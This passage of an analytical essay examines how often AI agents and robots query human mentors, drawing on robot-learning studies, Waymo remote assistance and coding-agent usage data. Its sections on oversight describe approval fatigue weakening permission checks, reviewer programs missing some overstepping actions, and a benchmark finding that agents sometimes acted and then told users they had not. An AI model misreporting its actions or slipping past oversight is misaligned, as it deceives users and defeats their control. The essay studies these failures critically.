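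Their method does improve on the earlier one in handling catastrophes that must be prevented several steps ahead. Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. In one of the new tasks, the puck needs about 12 steps to stop from full speed, so blocking the final action is too late. The agent therefore simulates its next several steps and lets the Blocker check them before it acts. This almost eliminated catastrophes in the puck tasks and reduced them in the others.

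### Robots that get stuck

More recent studies measure the labour on physical robots. Often, an operator watches a robot arm learn by trial and error and takes over with a hand controller when it goes wrong, and the robot also learns from these corrections. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, the method that later studies use as their baseline. On nearly all its tasks, the robot reached 100% success within 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the operator intervened less and less over that time. However, the operator decided when to step in, whereas in the theorems the agent decides when to ask for help.

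*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how operators spend their time. Its system estimates how close the robot is to finishing its task and, if progress stalls, steers it towards a more promising position saved from earlier attempts. Across five tasks, such as inserting a memory module and folding a towel, the operator controlled 14.6% of steps, compared with 34.3% under HIL-SERL, and the average success rate rose from 81% to 88%.

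Deng and colleagues conclude that most of the operators' work comes from slow, unproductive exploration and not from catastrophic failure. They infer this from the success of a system that reacts to stalls, and do not report how often operators took over for each reason. Failures on a tabletop are also fairly harmless, so the conclusion may not hold more widely. If it does, a bound on the queries an agent makes to avoid danger leaves out most of the mentor's work.

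The follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), reduced human control to 0.77% of steps, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL. The system learns when to let the robot act alone and when to use one of two automatic helpers. One steers the robot back towards a recorded demonstration, and the other plans the task as a series of simple movements. On a task that involved moving a ring, the robot's own policy was in control 36% of the time early in training and 91% at the end, while its success rate rose from zero to 88%. Because the system keeps testing the robot without help, the decline in its use of the helpers probably reflects learning.

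The robot still received help on 56% of training steps on average, nearly all of it automatic. If a known-safe policy counts as a mentor, the query rate was high and only the human share was low. The planning program was also essential, since the robot never succeeded on either of the two tasks where the researchers removed it. The method therefore suits jobs that someone can already write a program to do in large part.

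The 0.77% figure also excludes time spent watching. Training took between 29 and 131 minutes, depending on the task. In the longest run, the operator controlled the robot for only about 24 seconds, but a person remained available to override unsafe movements. If that person had to watch throughout, the labour was 131 minutes.

Intervention rates also vary greatly between experiments. Two studies used HIL-SERL to wipe a whiteboard with the same model of robot arm, and the operator controlled 30.5% of steps in one and 63.1% in the other. Much of the difference in intervention rates between two published methods may therefore come from the operator or the set-up.

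Other work from 2026 suggests that harder tasks need help for longer. In *Res-HIL* (2026), the harder of two peg-insertion tasks did. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reduced average training time from 80.7 to 63 minutes, but on its hardest assembly task the robot succeeded 62.5% of the time after 122 minutes. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AutoSERL, which replaces the operator's corrections with automatic ones derived from a single demonstration. On five of six tasks, it needed no more training time than HIL-SERL. When Lin and colleagues tested AutoSERL, people controlled 0.1% of steps when the robot inserted a tube, but 33.6% when it folded a towel.

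In all these studies, the learning period is so short that the failures remaining afterwards may matter more. If each success saves a minute of human work and each failure adds five, a method saves labour only if it fails less than one time in six, or 16.7%, the same break-even rate as earlier. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, the average failure rate was 10.3% for their own method, 16.3% for HIL-SERL and 26.3% for AutoSERL.

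### When the mentor is wrong

Human corrections are often poor. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, asked eight people with experience of remote control to supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They trained a separate, highly successful policy and scored each action using that policy's estimate of how quickly the robot could finish afterwards. The human's action scored better than the robot's own in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal.

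The participants also tended to step in after progress had stalled, which supports Deng and colleagues' account. By then the robot may be in an awkward position, which could partly explain why corrections scored worse than complete demonstrations. The scores are estimates, and they may be too low for a sensible approach that the reference policy never learned, such as grasping an object from the other side.

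Errors at this rate make each query much less valuable. Suppose a better action always gains one unit and a worse one always loses one. If the mentor's action is better 60% of the time, the average gain is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it takes five queries on average to gain as much as one query to a perfect mentor. It takes about two and a half at 69.9% and about 28 at 51.8%.

A guarantee measured against the mentor still holds when the mentor makes mistakes, but the standard it sets is lower, because an agent that matches its mentor perfectly also reproduces those mistakes.

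The problem is worse when regret compares the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe with the mentor's, as it does in Plaut and colleagues' work. Suppose a mentor causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 decisions. Over a million decisions, the mentor's chance of avoiding one is about e^−10, or 0.005%. An agent that is certain to cause a catastrophe therefore has a regret of only 0.00005. Since this agent meets almost any bound on regret, an operator can't use the bound to judge whether an agent is safe.

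One response is to treat corrections as hints. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) warns that an agent that purely imitates corrections may perform worse than it could have. Its method relies less on corrections in states where they are more uncertain. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the robot a small bonus for acting like the human, whose influence fades as interventions become rarer. In their experiments, this raised success rates by 10–50% and reduced human effort by about 30%. The robot can then outperform its mentor, but it does so by trial and error, so its mistakes must be recoverable.

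Realistic simulated mentors are hard to build for the same reason. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods by how well they worked with real people. A simulated person who stepped in when progress stalled produced the same ranking, but two others produced different ones. Even the best model predicted individual interventions poorly, as only 17.5% of those it predicted happened.

### The cost of being interrupted

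*LazyDAgger* (2021) measures the burden on a supervisor by counting switches between robot and human control, and reduced them by up to 79% compared with an earlier method, SafeDAgger. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, combine both costs in one formula:

burden = C × (L + I).

The robot requests help when a situation is unfamiliar or when it predicts that it will fail. C is the number of interventions, L is the time lost switching to human control and back, and I is the average length of an intervention.

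The formula shows that the burden on a person can rise even when they make a smaller share of the moves. In a simulated task where the robot placed a ring over a peg, a person made 42% of the moves in successful attempts during training and 20% afterwards. This share fell even though the number of interventions per attempt rose from 0.88 to 1.35, because each one was shorter. The total burden was higher after training if switching took longer than about 47 of the robot's steps. In a physical task where the robot threaded a cable around pegs, the human share fell from 25% to 2.4%, and the number of interventions per attempt fell from 1.42 to 0.4.

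Hoque and colleagues also tested ten people who each supervised three simulated robots on the ring task. Between requests, the participants played a card-matching game that stood in for other work. Each session lasted 350 steps. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical 10 steps for every interruption.

| Method | Interventions | Human steps | Card pairs found | Robot tasks completed | Human steps including switching |
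|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 3.0 | 455 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 5.1 | 320 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 9.2 | 258 |

With SafeDAgger, the total would exceed the length of the session. Participants also tried watching all three robots continuously and deciding when to help. The robots completed 5.1 tasks this way, compared with 9.2 when ThriftyDAgger triggered the requests for help, and the participants had no time for the card game. The study was small and the sessions were short, but it suggests that a person's time can be better spent answering a robot's well-timed requests for help than keeping watch.

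### One supervisor, many robots

With ThriftyDAgger, each robot needed human control for about 60 of the 350 steps, or 17% of the time. One person with no other work could therefore give at most about six such robots all the help they need. Robots have to wait even in much smaller groups, because two sometimes need help at once. With three robots, each stood idle for about 7% of the session. One person could look after a hundred robots only if each needed help less than 1% of the time.

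A fleet of robots that shares what it learns finishes the learning period sooner. At the earlier pace, a hundred robots make a million decisions in about a month instead of eight years, but their queries also arrive a hundred times faster. If the robots ask about one decision in six and each query takes a person six minutes, they keep a hundred people busy. Sharing saves labour compared with training each robot separately, but the fleet still needs many mentors at the start.

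In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied how to divide human attention among robots that share one policy, measuring the fleet's total reward per unit of human time. In simulations with 100 robots and a physical test with four arms and two remote operators, their method scored up to 8.8 times higher than the alternatives. Early in training, it leaves stuck robots idle so that people can teach other robots, since each lesson improves the whole fleet, but this works only if stuck robots can wait safely.

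One remote assistant can serve many robotaxis in a commercial fleet. In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, although not every vehicle is necessarily on the road at once. At over 400,000 rides a week, that is less than two minutes of staffing per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the assistants advise the vehicles but do not drive them, so most of this help is closer to clarification than to handing over control. Waymo's figures are self-reported and cover staff rather than requests, so the query rate can't be calculated from them. In March, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a Senate investigation that criticized the whole industry for disclosing so little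 about its remote operators.

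## Deployed agents: whether asking declines over real working lives

Coding agents have left a much fuller public record than robotaxis. In a coding agent, a language model acts on a user's request by editing files and running commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. The model may stop to ask a clarifying question when it is unsure what the user wants, or the software around it may require permission for certain commands, however sure the model is. Both take up a person's time, but neither is quite a query in the earlier sense, because the agent keeps control after a clarifying question and a permission prompt only lets the user allow or refuse.

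### What an answer can change

Learning makes queries rare only if the mentor's answers change what the agent does later. The agents in the theorems learn this way, but a language model retains answers only to a limited extent.

A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed within a release. During a session, an answer to the agent's question can affect later steps because it remains in the text the model reads. After the session, the answer has an effect only if a person or program has saved it, for instance in a settings file or in project notes that the agent loads at the start of a later session. The developer can also train the next model on records from many users.

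With permission prompts, the written record can be crude. OpenAI lets Codex users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, and Claude Code users can save permanent rules. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. For 43%, the rule covered something as broad as every command that starts Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Plaut and colleagues' agent reuses an answer only in similar situations. A rule for all Python commands applies one answer to programs that may share only a language, so the prompts stop even though the agent has not learned which programs are safe.

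Retraining can improve a model's asking beyond the kind of task it was trained on. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for questions about real gaps in its instructions and penalized it for irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. The model learned when to ask, whereas the agents in the theorems learn the answers. This kind of training will make a model ask more if it used to ask too little.

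The next model may not keep the skill. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and hold back on the other, which differs by a single change, such as a contradiction in the instructions. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back correctly more often than older ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models were better at acting but worse at holding back. Benchmarks published in April, July and October 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 5.5 respectively, so a user may change models several times in a year.

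### How often agents ask and people step in

The largest independent record, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), contains almost 18,000 sessions from 589 developers who agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in about 3% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the user. Across all the agents in the data, 8,601 of two million tool calls, or 0.43%, were to the question tool.

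Both figures are far below a break-even rate of one in six. But users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, and they responded to another 45.7% with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. If we count these as queries too, the query rate is about one half. The agent then saves time only if dealing with an average correction takes less time than an uncorrected turn saves. (The 45.7% is approximate, because a language model did the labelling and agreed with human labels in 79% of test cases.)

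Users also make many decisions without being asked. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A bound on queries would leave out most of this work, as it would for the robot operators.

In *SWE-chat*, the rates of asking, interruption and pushback stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026. This doesn't rule out a decline for individual users, since new ones kept joining. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%.

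Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent, but acknowledges that these users may also be giving it harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions presumably found the tool worth keeping, so the comparison does not show how a typical beginner would change with experience.

The type of work also affects how often agents ask. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In *SWE-chat*, agents asked in 6.8% of turns that involved writing code and 2.7% of turns that involved reviewing it. A user who moves from writing to reviewing will therefore see fewer questions even if the agent has learned nothing.

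Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, while Baumann and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies looked at different groups of users and may have counted different things. Among the Claude Code stops that Anthropic classified, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

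Most stretches of unassisted work are short. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and 20 seconds in *SWE-chat*. In Anthropic's data, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. In *SWE-chat* it was 55 minutes. OpenAI saw GPT-5-Codex work alone for more than seven hours in tests in 2025, so users leave agents alone for much less time than the agents can run.

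The closest match to the theorems comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But newer models and more practised users could explain both changes, even if no agent learned from the answers it received.

### When the user stops checking

A user who is tired of prompts can make an agent look more independent than it is. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless.

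Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful than ordinary users.

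At these rates, people stop few dangerous commands for the time they spend on prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 contains a dangerous command and that a person spends five seconds on each prompt. If people stop 13.6% of the dangerous commands, they spend about 10 hours on prompts for each one they stop. If they stop 5%, they spend about 28 hours.

The break-even formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that the hundredth answer is as good as the first. Theorems that assume a fixed mentor leave it out too, since the mentor here is a user who gives worse answers the more often the agent asks. An agent also incurs no regret for running a dangerous command that the user would have approved.

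Both companies now let a second program answer most permission requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative count from Codex use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval. The reviewing program approved 713 and refused seven. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it asked the user.

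Suppose that each action the agent takes alone saves the user ten seconds and each interruption takes two minutes of the user's time. The user then breaks even if the agent interrupts on 7.7% of actions. With 720 interruptions over 10,000 actions, a rate of 7.2%, the user saves less than two hours. With three interruptions, the user saves nearly 28 hours.

None of this gain comes from the agent learning. OpenAI's documentation describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and the agent still submits 720 requests. The program isn't a known-safe mentor, because it caught 90.3% of the artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its task, not all of them. In Anthropic's experiment, the equivalent program blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, still far better than the testers did.

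An operator could have a fresh reviewer examine a sample of unchecked actions to find out whether the agent has learned or its user has stopped checking. If the agent has learned, the reviewer should find fewer mistakes in the sample than in the agent's early work.

### Whether agents ask at the right moment

Each HiL-Bench task contains three to five gaps or contradictions that the agent discovers only as it works. Four leading models passed 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information from the start. When they had to notice these problems and ask a simulated person about them, they passed 4–24%.

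An agent that asks about most of the gaps in a task can still fail often when there are several. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps. If an agent asks about each of four gaps with that probability, independently, it asks about all four only 14% of the time. The benchmark allows three attempts, which raises the chance that at least one attempt covers all four to 36%. Opus 4.6 passed 39% of the tasks.

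When an agent asks matters as much as which question it asks. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, left one piece of information out of each task and supplied it at a fixed point. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on the benchmark where timing had the clearest effect.

| When the agent got the information | Goal was unclear | Input was missing |
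|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Learning the goal 10% of the way through adds 38 percentage points, nine or ten times the four points added by learning it halfway through. The samples were small, but the difference is large. In a separate test where models could ask whenever they chose, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50%. As in CoinRun, the agents tended to ask after they had gone wrong.

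In *AgentAbstain*, the best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59.1% of those they should not have. They were no better at holding back when a task would change something than when it only called for a report, although an agent that planned for the worst would treat these two cases very differently. In 2.6% of the cases where it should have held back, the agent acted and then told the user that it had not.

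Newer models have a related problem. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on the same web tasks worded by different simulated people. Average completion fell from 68.9% with the original instructions to 44.1% with the reworded ones. The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of the questions were about something the person had left out.

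Asking more questions would not have fixed most of the failures. In 59.9% of the cases where a model did worse with the reworded instructions than with the original ones, the person had stated the requirement and the model had tried to meet it but failed. When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question, its completion rate on the reworded tasks went from 43.4% to 42.1%. On tasks with the original wording that involved taking an action, the rate fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated users answered with extra constraints that the scoring did not recognize.

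An agent that stops selectively can lose very little helpfulness. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) scores safety and helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3. An explicit instruction to quit when unsure raised Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score by 1.215 and lowered its helpfulness score by 0.015. Offering the option to quit without emphasizing safety raised safety scores by only 0.17 on average. A designer can therefore make an agent much more cautious with an instruction, without waiting for it to learn.

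### What counts as the horizon

The theorems compare the number of queries with the number of decisions, so the result depends on whose decisions we count. Anthropic reports about four turns in a typical session and about ten actions per turn, or about 40 decisions per session. Sessions in *SWE-chat* are longer and average about 110 tool calls. The developers in *SWE-chat* averaged about 3,400 tool calls each over nine months. At that pace, a single user would take about two centuries to reach a million calls.

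A model shared by many users accumulates decisions much faster. If a million people each run one typical session per working day, the model makes 40 million decisions a day and a billion in five weeks. The better of Plaut and colleagues' upper bounds on the query rate, leaving out constants and assuming three numbers describe each input, is 56% for 110 decisions, 18% for a million and 7.5% for a billion.

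Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of decision on which every user would want the same answer, such as whether a certain command permanently deletes data. People make mistakes, so it takes 20 answers to settle each kind. Each user's agent faces ten such decisions a day, spread evenly across the kinds. An agent that learned only from its own user would take eight years to collect the 20,000 answers it needs. A million agents that pooled their answers could collect that many in the first minute of the working day.

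But this requires every answer to reach every agent at once. If the developer instead retrains the model every three months, each agent keeps asking until the next release, or about 600 times rather than 20,000 times over eight years. Together, though, the users answer 600 million questions when 20,000 would have been enough. When the agents stop asking depends almost entirely on the release schedule, which none of the theorems cover. The developer could put the questions to a small sample of users, but all the other agents would then have to wait or guess, and a new release can't undo a guess that led into a trap.

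Pooling also magnifies any bias in the answers. If the 20 answers come from people who refuse a clearly dangerous command 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did, a majority of the 20 would refuse it less than once in 50,000 times. The shared model would then rate the command acceptable with high confidence, and the next release would spread that error to every user.

### Uncertainty that keeps arriving

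Pooled answers help only where users want the same thing. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions with five models and a simulated version of each user. Which model performed best depended on how the users specified and developed their requests. When 16 people saw replays of their own sessions with different agents, 14 changed their ranking of the agents.

The work also changes. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis doubled to about 20%. When Baumann and colleagues sorted users' prompts by topic, 52.4% did not fit into any group. Their method only recognized groups of at least 520 prompts, so many of these prompts may still have closely resembled others. But an agent that relies on similar past cases would have fewer to draw on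 than one would expect from the total number of prompts.

In this example, a user has 50 personal preferences, such as which changes need a review and who may receive a report. The agent faces ten decisions that depend on them each working day, or 2,500 a year. It asks about each preference the first time it comes up and keeps the answer for as long as its memory lasts. Every preference comes up at least once a month. The table shows how many questions the user gets in the first year.

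| How long the agent remembers | New preferences after the first month | Questions in the first year | Query rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently | None | 50 | 2% |
| Permanently | 10 a month | 160 | 6.4% |
| Until a new model arrives, every three months | 10 a month | 280 | 11.2% |
| Until the end of the day | Any number | Up to 2,500 | Up to 100% |

Only the agent in the top row has a query rate that goes to zero. The second agent's rate levels off at 4.8% for as long as the user's work keeps changing. The agents in the first three rows still all save time in their first year, given a break-even rate of one in six. The agent that forgets overnight could lose time every day, because it may have to ask about the same preferences again.

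These figures assume that the agent makes good use of what it remembers, which is doubtful. *PersonaCUABench* found that when GPT-6 Astra was given a profile of its user, its completion rate fell by 2.7 percentage points on information tasks and did not clearly change on the others. The paper did not test memory that builds up over repeated sessions. Serving more people would not lower the rates in the table, because an agent with a million users who have different preferences would need a million times as many answers.
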